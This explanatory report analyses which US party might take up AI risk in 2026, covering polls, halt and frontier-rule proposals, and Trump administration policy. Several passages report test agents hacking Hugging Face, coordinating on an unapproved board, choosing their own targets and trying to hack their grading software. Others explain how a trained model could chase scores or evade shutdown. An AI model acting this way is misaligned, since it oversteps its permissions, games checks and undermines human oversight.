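# Which US party would claim AI risk as its own issue

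## What it means for a party to claim AI risk

In American politics, "AI risk" usually means the danger that advanced artificial intelligence could cause vast harm, up to killing everyone. For years it mainly concerned researchers and some of the companies that build the technology. In 2026 it reached Congress and an election campaign. Neither party as a whole has called for stopping companies from building more capable AI, which is what the most worried people want. Both parties have reasons to take up that cause and reasons to avoid it, and their general reputations on business and regulation are a poor guide to which one will.

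### Frontier AI and the fear of losing control

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The newest models often work as agents, which means that a person gives them a goal and they plan and carry out the steps themselves, sometimes alongside many copies. Superintelligence would be AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks, and nobody has built it yet. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order telling the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "AI", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The word therefore now has two senses in Washington. The order's phrase covers even an ordinary chatbot, while people who want to ban superintelligence mean only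 AI that exceeds human ability.

The makers of such a system could lose control of it because they train its behavior rather than write it line by line. They strengthen whatever produces good scores, then test the result. The model may pursue something slightly different from what they intended, such as the score itself instead of honest work. In a weak model, this fault is a nuisance that engineers can address by retraining, but a model that can write software, break into computers and recognize a test might hide the fault or work around attempts to shut it down.

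AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, feared that this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing also included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

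### The events of 2026

Warnings of this kind predated that autumn. In January, Amodei wrote a 38-page essay on what he saw as the imminent danger of civilization-level damage. Axios previewed the essay in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In July, an event gave people a concrete example to cite.

While OpenAI was testing its models, agents in the test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Its head, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview that CBS News published in August (2026). Outsiders first believed that one or two agents had done it. Two investigators from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and published their findings on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*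 (2026). Roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. They were trying to work out how to get past a common test of hacking skill.

Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he was alarmed that the agents had picked targets nobody gave them and had tried to hack the software that graded their work. He guessed that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The break-in is well documented, but the catastrophe is a forecast by the head of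 OpenAI's chief rival. Amodei also acknowledged milder incidents at his own company, Anthropic.

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, posted on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees backed him, including Evan Hubinger, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, responded that week by calling for urgent action. But the senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

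The company heads then joined in on Saturday, September 12, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Within about an hour, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed at 7 p.m.

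Critics disputed the companies' motives from the first day. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI czar, dared the companies to slow down by themselves. If they did not, he wrote, they were either seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms shape to keep competitors out, or staging an election-season stunt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked why the industry should police itself at all. Their suspicions were similar, but Sacks wanted the government to stay out, while Karpf thought that a few unconstrained companies racing for market share were likely to produce the worst outcomes.

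Trump dismissed the warnings, and at the end of September six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. On November 3 Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January 2027, but Trump will be in office for two more years and can veto what they pass.

### A halt, frontier rules and limits on visible effects

Politicians who say they want to "do something about AI" may mean quite different things, and much of the confusion about which party is "against AI" comes from treating these as the same.

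A halt is a legal stop to developing more capable AI, whether for a fixed time or for good. The idea goes back at least to a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. Its chief sponsors in Congress are Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that they want to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Under a halt, developing a more capable model is illegal even if the model does well on tests.

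Frontier rules let development continue under conditions. Lawmakers can require tests and outside audits, make companies liable for harm, require a license, or give someone the power to shut a system down. Proposals of this sort came from both parties in September. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a plan that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill to make developers build in a "kill switch" that a human can activate. Moran also wrote that week that "we need AI to flourish", so supporting such rules does not mean wanting to halt development.

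The company heads belong here as well, despite the headlines about brakes. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company with access much like an employee's, then having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models for signs of danger to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thought current models were worth studying, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

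By November he had turned this into an outline for legislation, published in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It included risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and a general pacing of the frontier. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build it first and that its benefits are great, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

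The two demands can overlap. A limit on the speed of development could be so strict that it stops development, and a license that no model could ever earn would also be a halt. The test is whether some company could meet the conditions and carry on. "Slow down" fits either demand. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said after Amodei's essay that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up, but it is impossible to tell from those words alone which kind of law he would vote for.

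Other demands concern effects that voters can already see. Data centers, the large computing sites that AI runs on, use a lot of local electricity and water. Workers fear for their jobs, and parents worry about what chatbots tell their children. People can have these concerns without believing in superintelligence, and the remedies usually don't slow frontier development. A state can make a chatbot company check its users' ages while the company trains a far stronger model, and a retraining program for laid-off workers doesn't slow any laboratory. A halt to frontier development, in turn, would leave today's chatbots on the market and wouldn't reverse today's layoffs. The two kinds of demand overlap in the data center moratorium, a temporary stop to building these sites. Frontier models need enormous computing power, so a moratorium over a wide enough area would slow them too, even if its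 sponsors cared only about electricity bills. A local moratorium would mostly move the construction elsewhere.

A party can therefore claim one of these demands without taking up the others. House Republican leaders came close to doing this in September, when Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers and days later rejected calls for an emergency moratorium on AI.

### How a claimed issue would show

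A party has claimed an issue when its leaders, allied groups and voters have taken it up and the public therefore links it to that party. Expressing concern about AI is not enough, since many politicians in both parties do so. Anyone can check for four signs that a party has claimed the issue.

One sign that a side is starting to claim a demand is that it supplies nearly all the sponsors of a type of bill and nearly all the votes for it. In September 2026, neither party had claimed the kill switch, which had a Democrat and a Republican behind it. The ban on superintelligence had sponsors from only one side, but they were two lawmakers from a party's left wing, far short of the party as a whole. Votes in the new Congress will need careful interpretation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so a Democrat can vote for a strict AI bill in 2027 fairly sure that it will never become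 law. Such a vote carries little risk for the Democrat and is therefore weak evidence that the party has claimed the issue.

A presidential nominee or a party platform that adopts the demand would be much stronger evidence, because a nominee has to defend the position in front of the whole country. That cannot happen before 2028, but by September 18 the Associated Press was reporting, in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026), that possible contenders were already positioning themselves. The content of their responses matters. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, for instance, proposed a select committee on AI with subpoena power, which a party could support without committing itself to a halt, frontier rules or anything else.

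For a party to claim AI risk, its allied groups have to insist on the issue, for example by withholding endorsements or money from candidates who refuse to take it up. A union, church network or donors' club that only lists AI among thirty concerns is not insisting. Finally, voters have to trust the party on the issue, which pollsters measure by asking which party would handle it better. The wording of the question matters a great deal, because a voter who trusts Democrats on "AI" may be thinking about jobs and have no view on whether anyone should stop training new models.

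Climate change shows that an issue can stay shared for years before one party claims it, and that the signs of a claim may not all appear at once. As late as 2008, the Republican presidential nominee, John McCain, campaigned on a cap on greenhouse gas emissions. By 2022, the largest climate spending law in the country's history had passed without a single Republican vote, the big environmental groups endorsed Democrats almost exclusively, and voters trusted Democrats more on the subject.

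### Base, donors and worldview

Political scientists disagree about who decides whether a party takes up an issue such as AI risk. Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that ambitious politicians run parties and put together whatever promises will win elections. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn et al., 2012) argues instead that a US party is a coalition of interest groups and activists, each with its own demands on government, and that these groups use nominations to choose candidates who will deliver. Successful politicians are then mainly the groups' reliable agents, as McCarty and Schickler (2018) put it in their review of the debate. The two views differ less in practice, because even if politicians make the decisions, they must attend to the groups' interests and build them into the party's offer, as Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here* notes about the Downs view. On either account,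 a party adopts a new demand when someone in the coalition wants it badly and nobody with comparable influence is determined to keep it out.

It therefore makes sense to ask the same questions about every faction that might take up a halt. Its base, the voters and activists it relies on most, may want a halt or may only want cheaper electricity. Its donors may fund the cause or punish the faction for taking it up, and a halt threatens some of the richest companies in the world far more directly than a reporting rule does. Its worldview, the beliefs its members use to explain their demands, may or may not include a reason to forbid a technology outright. A religious conviction about what only humans should do could be such a reason, as could a deep distrust of corporations. A ban is hard to justify for people who believe that markets should decide or that America must beat China. The China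 objection extends well beyond Trump's circle. Amodei himself accepted that democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead allows, since projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead.

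## What voters wanted and whom they trusted in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and few expected either party to handle it well. The best source is AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey by the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. It covered 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, about two weeks after Coxon's post and the company heads' statements, and has a margin of error of 2.9 points. Its results deserve extra weight because the center recruits its panel at random from the population, while many online pollsters rely on people who signed up to answer surveys.

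In that survey, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) said it was too fast, but this was still the majority view in Trump's own party, even though he had spent the month dismissing the warnings.

Other pollsters found smaller numbers. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic firm, got 57% early in the year. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported on September 16 that half of 1,502 registered voters thought AI was moving too fast. Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who lost a race for Congress after the AI industry made him a top target, commissioned that poll for his new organization. If he tilted the questions, the effect doesn't show in this figure, which is lower than AP-NORC's.

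AP-NORC also asked what the government should care about. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that about eight in ten people called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half felt that way about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Republicans put more weight on China and economic growth, and Democrats on the environment, but voters in both parties agreed on human control and jobs. These results are awkward for politicians who treat the race with China as the decisive argument against slowing down. However, respondents could call every item very important and didn't have to choose between human control and staying ahead of China.

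### Which party voters trusted on AI

When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. The largest group, 39%, said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

The question measures a party's reputation on an issue, and on most subjects loyal voters name their own party. Most Americans identify with a party or lean toward one, so if they had done the same here, each party would have scored around 40% or more. The result was 23 to 21, which means roughly half of each party's own voters did not name it. This suggests that neither party had claimed the issue, whereas a 45 to 45 tie would have meant that both had taken positions and were competing over it.

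The answers depend a good deal on the options a poll offers. In April, Fox News (2026) made voters pick one of the two parties, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party and 13% chose the Democrats. NBC News had offered more options in a poll of 1,000 registered voters, which The Washington Times (2026) dated to February 27 through March 3. Particle.news' *NBC Poll* puts the Republicans at 20%, the Democrats at 19%, neither at 33%, and "about the same" at 24%. NBC's wording differs from AP-NORC's, so small changes between those two polls mean little. It is more telling that support for both parties barely changed between them, despite the Hugging Face break-in and a month of doomsday warnings.

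Trump's own ratings on AI were poor. AP-NORC found that 31% approved of how he handled it and 67% disapproved. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from September 15 and 16, found that 19% approved, 52% disapproved and 29% were unsure. Its published results name neither a pollster nor a sponsor, so they deserve less trust than AP-NORC's. Among Republicans in that poll, 77% approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Most Republican voters had not yet adopted their president's position on AI, so a Republican who challenged him on it would have faced more undecided voters than hostile ones.

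Voters distinguished more sharply between the parties on data centers. After the election, Hart Research found a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported. Climate Power, a campaign group with an obvious interest in the result, paid for the poll. The Democrats had also just won a landslide, and voters who have turned against one party tend to prefer the other on nearly everything. Both factors may have inflated the advantage, but it is still much larger than two points.

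The records of people in office are consistent with this. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) on five subjects. The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Party predicted a member's position only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

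Some Republicans also wanted to pause data center construction. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) named Mike Rogers in Michigan and Stacy Garrity, the nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, among others. Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio, wanted a "conditional moratorium". By November, Democrats led on data centers, the most visible part of AI, but had no comparable lead on AI itself.

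### Support for rules and support for a halt

Large majorities of voters favor AI rules of almost any kind. In May, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2026). In *Trump and AI*, 76% of likely voters said they prioritized safety most, and 12% said innovation. Half a year earlier, Balara (2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI, even when the question gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason to go fast. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest of surveys compiled by the campaign group Public Citizen, reported that nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation.

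Fewer polls asked about a halt, and their wording needs a close look. In the most direct one, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described it as a plan to "temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit the development of superintelligent programs". The pause would last until a new federal regulator had set rules. Of those polled, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. The firm released the results the day after Coxon's post, so most of the answers probably predate that week's alarm. Majority support for a pause also predates the bill, as roughly six in ten respondents favored pausing some kinds of AI research in 2023 polling.

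Bryson Gillette, a public affairs company, asked 1,000 registered voters at the end of September about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% of voters opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. People can oppose a product without supporting a law against it, so the 58% is at best a guess at the upper limit of support for a ban among the same voters.

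A Politico poll asked over 2,000 adults what they would do if they were working on AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. 62% would stop and "hope that other labs see the same signs and also decide to stop", while, perhaps surprisingly, 38% would keep going. The question assumes that the danger signs have appeared, which is what people disagree about, and it concerns a personal decision at work rather than a vote. The poll therefore doesn't support the conclusion Wilkins (2026) drew from it in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI*, that an anti-AI candidate for president would crush a pro-AI one.

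Several of these polls published results by party. For comparison, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a random panel of 1,320 adults in June and July whether AI was regulated too much or too little (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| What respondents said | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
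| There is too little regulation of AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| They would stop work on AI at signs of danger to humanity | Politico poll, in Wilkins | 66% | 55% | 11 |
| They support a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | 72% | 63% | 9 |
| They prioritize safety over innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |

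Taken at face value, polls show majorities in both parties supporting a halt, though support is about 10 to 20 points lower than for the broadest statements in favor of rules and safety. That support may be less solid than it appears. More Republicans backed a pause and a ban (63%) than said there was too little regulation of AI (58%), even though a ban is about the strictest regulation possible. The samples and timing differ, but the more likely explanation is that many people have no settled view and agree with a proposal that sounds prudent when an interviewer describes it.

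Support also falls when a poll question mentions a policy's drawbacks. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), released by the campaign group Demand Progress in October 2025, reported that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57% wanted more oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". That is a drop of 22 points after the mention of one mild drawback, in a poll whose sponsor wanted high numbers. Opponents of a halt would go well beyond slower progress and talk about China, retirement savings invested in technology stocks, and medical research. A realistic guess is that a halt would start a real campaign with a majority and lose a good part of it, though nobody can know how much until someone runs one.

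Republican and Democratic voters differed less over halting AI than over how fast it should develop, so Republicans didn't seem to object to a ban as such. A Republican politician could have endorsed one without contradicting most of the party's voters. That may change, because voters often take their position on an unfamiliar bill from the people who promote it. Republicans who liked the idea in a survey might like it less once they know it as Bernie Sanders's bill.

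### Who worries more within each party

Democrats have been more worried about AI than Republicans for some time. They were more likely to say AI was moving too fast in an earlier Fox News poll, and more likely to want a slower pace in Fox's December 2025 poll and again in September 2026. The parties were closer on whether AI would threaten the future of humanity. In a late 2025 survey described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed it would. The two parties' voters also supported strict government regulation about equally, although the researchers had expected a partisan divide because Republicans usually resist regulating business.

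Some of the gap may come from which party holds the White House. The Washington Times (2026) cited a Pew Research Center finding that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had some or a lot of trust in the United States to regulate AI well. Republicans tend to distrust regulators, so they were most likely thinking of Trump's government. Under a Democratic president those numbers could easily reverse, and Republicans might become somewhat less calm about AI's speed.

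Polls going back to 2023 show that voters as a whole have become more worried about AI taking jobs. Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 77% were concerned about this in December 2025, up nine points from June 2023. The data for each party cover too short a period to show a clear trend. Between Annenberg's winter and summer surveys of 2026, the share who saw too little regulation of AI rose from 53% to 58% among Republicans and from 77% to 80% among Democrats. These changes could be due to chance, because each survey included only a few hundred people from each party.

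Opinion has shifted most visibly by age. In the earlier Fox poll, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast. By December 2025, the under-30s were the ones who leaned toward a slower pace, and in AP-NORC's September poll they were again more concerned than people over 60. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults, who grew more skeptical about its effect on jobs. Younger voters lean Democratic, so this trend helps explain why worry is higher in that party, and it gives Democratic politicians more reason to respond than Republican ones.

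Much less is known about how views of AI vary by religion and education, which matter for the argument that churchgoing or working-class Republicans could champion the cause. AP-NORC published no breakdown by either. The nearest figure is from Fox's April poll, where 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavorable view of AI, compared with 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents. Because that group includes a good many Republican voters, the figure is weak evidence that the populist right has an audience. But it measures general dislike of AI and doesn't separate the group's Republicans from its Democrats.

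### How much AI weighed in the vote

Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that 64% of people hold if none of them votes on it. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published four days before the election in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reviewed the evidence on how much AI mattered to voters. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue, fewer than 0.5% said that AI or data centers mattered most to their vote, which put the subject joint 19th, while the economy came first with 22%. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 3% thought AI was the most important problem facing the country. AI came last of 13 issues in the Bores poll. Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39 in January, although its importance had grown more over the previous year than that of any other issue.

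In exit polls, a majority of voters called data centers a top issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities opposed building them in their own community.

The two sets of results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter who has to name one issue says "the economy", but the same voter may well call data centers a top issue when a pollster mentions them, along with prices, health care and corruption. So the exit poll shows that most people had heard of the subject and cared about it, while the free-choice polls show that hardly anyone put it first. Neither kind of poll separates worry about electricity bills from worry about superintelligence.

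The clearest votes against the industry were local. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) counted 41 ballot measures on data centers nationwide, 40 of which went against the industry. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter. Voters in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operational limits on large data center companies that seek tax breaks, a much milder step than the halts and bans that Merchant's summary suggests.

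The places behind the 40-to-1 score weren't a representative sample of the country. Measures reach the ballot where residents are already angry, often about a specific project, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that most ballots had no data center question at all. National surveys also found majority opposition, but by smaller margins. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. In the summer, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* put opposition at 63%, up 21 points since Emerson last asked, and support at 27%.

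It is harder to tell whether any of this changed who won. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) argued that anger about data centers had helped Democrats in key races. Three governor's races give this some support. The Democrats who took Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all campaigned hard against data centers, and all three states have many of them. Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it went to press as AI boosters, but it didn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, so the figure proves little. The wave was so large that Republicans in competitive seats were going to lose whatever they thought of AI.

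The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. That seems right. Too few voters put AI first for it to explain a victory that included Kansas and South Carolina and was by some measures the Democrats' best since Watergate. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) added in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI probably touched issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and the feeling that government serves the wealthy. If so, AI helped Democrats as one more example of a complaint they were already making.

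Campaign professionals evidently thought the issue was worth advertising on. Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races for Congress and governor, according to a count in Semafor that Merchant quoted. Most of the Democratic House committee's messaging on the subject attacked Republicans over tax breaks for data center developers. An ad in Montana was closer to the fear behind calls to halt AI development. In it, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

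A small group of voters can still matter if it cares enough about an issue. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political committees that back AI safety candidates, argued that campaigns win by adding up groups of committed voters, even small ones. Hashim and colleagues cited his argument and compared AI to guns and abortion, which rarely rank among most voters' top five issues but have single-issue followings large enough to swing elections. Those followings took decades of organizing to build, and their members will abandon a candidate over that one issue. Edgewater's voters may feel as strongly about data centers, but a politician can satisfy them by having the data centers built somewhere else.

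## The Trump administration, from the AI Action Plan to the race for superintelligence

Donald Trump barely mentioned AI in his 2024 campaign. *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025) identifies his most serious remarks on the subject as those he made in a conversation with the YouTuber Logan Paul. Trump worried that a deepfake, a convincing AI forgery, could start a nuclear war. "We have to be very careful with it," he said, but he had also concluded that AI was coming regardless and that America had to lead China. As president he built his policy on the need to lead, and by September 2026 he was calling warnings about AI a hoax.

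### The AI Action Plan

Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In February, Vice President JD Vance presented the new approach at an AI summit in Paris. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists the four priorities he gave: keep America in the lead, resist excessive regulation, keep ideological censorship out of AI systems, and make sure American workers benefit. Vance also promised that AI would never replace human beings.

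The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. The plan has three "pillars": faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. It contains more than 90 policy goals, by the count in R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. It has no legal force of its own and consists mostly of recommended actions for federal agencies.

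The plan, reproduced in full as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, begins with a call for the White House budget office to work with every agency to repeal or revise rules that needlessly hinder AI. Officials would review Federal Trade Commission investigations opened under Biden, in case their legal theories put too great a burden on AI companies. Agencies that fund AI would consider how strictly a state regulates it, and limit funding where the state's rules might make the money less effective. The plan left states free to pass "prudent laws", but CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* notes that Trump later signed an order on preemption, the overriding of state AI laws by the federal government.

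Most of what the government was to build, or help companies build, was physical. Agencies were to speed up environmental permits for data centers, offer federal land for them, and keep power plants from closing early. The Commerce Department was to assemble export packages of American chips, models and software for allied countries. It was also to tighten controls on chips going to rivals, possibly by using built-in features that reveal a chip's location.

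Some passages of the AI Action Plan address risk. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. They wanted the Pentagon's research agency to start a program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on ways to control AI systems, and on making them resistant to attack. A center in the Commerce Department would work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The plan also called for every institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, a requirement the government would enforce instead of relying on promises.

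Some people who worry about frontier AI were pleased with parts of the plan. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) put the section on testing models for national security risks first among the plan's promising parts. But the danger described in these passages is mostly misuse of AI by criminals or hostile states. Where the plan deals with unpredictable models, the stated worry is that the military can't rely on them, and it hardly mentions that developers might lose control of one. The plan also gives officials no new power to stop a company whose model fails a test, and its firmest safety duty falls on biology laboratories. Even so, a Republican could quote the plan in support of mandatory testing, though not in support of halting AI development.

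### From voluntary tests to the Super Intelligence Force

In 2026 the administration had an executive order on AI ready to sign, but Sacks and others blocked it, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #170*. Trump did sign an order in June, which set up a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

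That same month, the administration took the far more drastic step of banning Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). They relied on export control law because no AI safety law gave them the power. The ban didn't stop the development of new models, but it took leading models off the market, which no call for a pause had ever done, and Trump's government imposed it without asking Congress.

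None of this softened Trump's response when the company heads called for slower progress on September 12. The next day in Ireland he told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He granted that some regulation was needed, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), but he gave no specifics and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" he didn't name. On Monday he phoned in to a conference where Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was speaking, and called the danger a hoax. He also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

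Other leading Republicans gave calmer versions of the same answer. Vance said the companies' pleas for government oversight felt like a "Trojan horse". Speaker Mike Johnson repeated Sacks's point that worried companies could slow themselves down. Basu reported that Johnson also offered to call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress didn't yet understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies to meet first.

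At the United Nations on September 22, Trump made the quarrel partisan. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had just called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it and said that the people now predicting death by AI were the same ones who had predicted death by global warming (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He also told the assembly that the winner of the AI race would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world (paraphrased in Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). The comparison with climate change may matter more in the long run than the talk of winning. Most Republicans had no fixed opinion on AI risk, but many had long had firm opinions of climate scientists and the UN, and Trump invited them to put AI researchers in the same category.

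Yet that same week Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China, who was visiting Washington, to open a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump later played the agreement down, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

On September 29, Johnson got much of the meeting he wanted when the company heads signed the accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but no court can enforce them. Several companies were already doing some of these things. In a single sentence, the accord suggested that it might in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei called the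 accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence", signed the same day, gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That put the deadline at the end of November. Trump also wanted Congress to write the new name into law. The order could be awkward for his opponents, even if it looks like mere branding. If federal law used "super intelligence" for all AI, the sponsors of a bill to ban superintelligence would have to spend their time explaining that it wouldn't ban chatbots.

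On October 4, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and its main job is to keep America in the lead. It is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, which the White House would have less reason to require if it really thought the worry about AI was a hoax.

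### Whether the party follows its president

Many people assume that Trump's stance settles the matter for Republicans. Republican politicians adopt his position because they depend on his endorsement and fear his anger. Republican voters trust those politicians, and Trump most of all, so they adopt it too. The position could outlast Trump because Republicans already find the race with China a convincing reason for it. If this is right, either the Democrats will take up the demand for a halt or nobody will.

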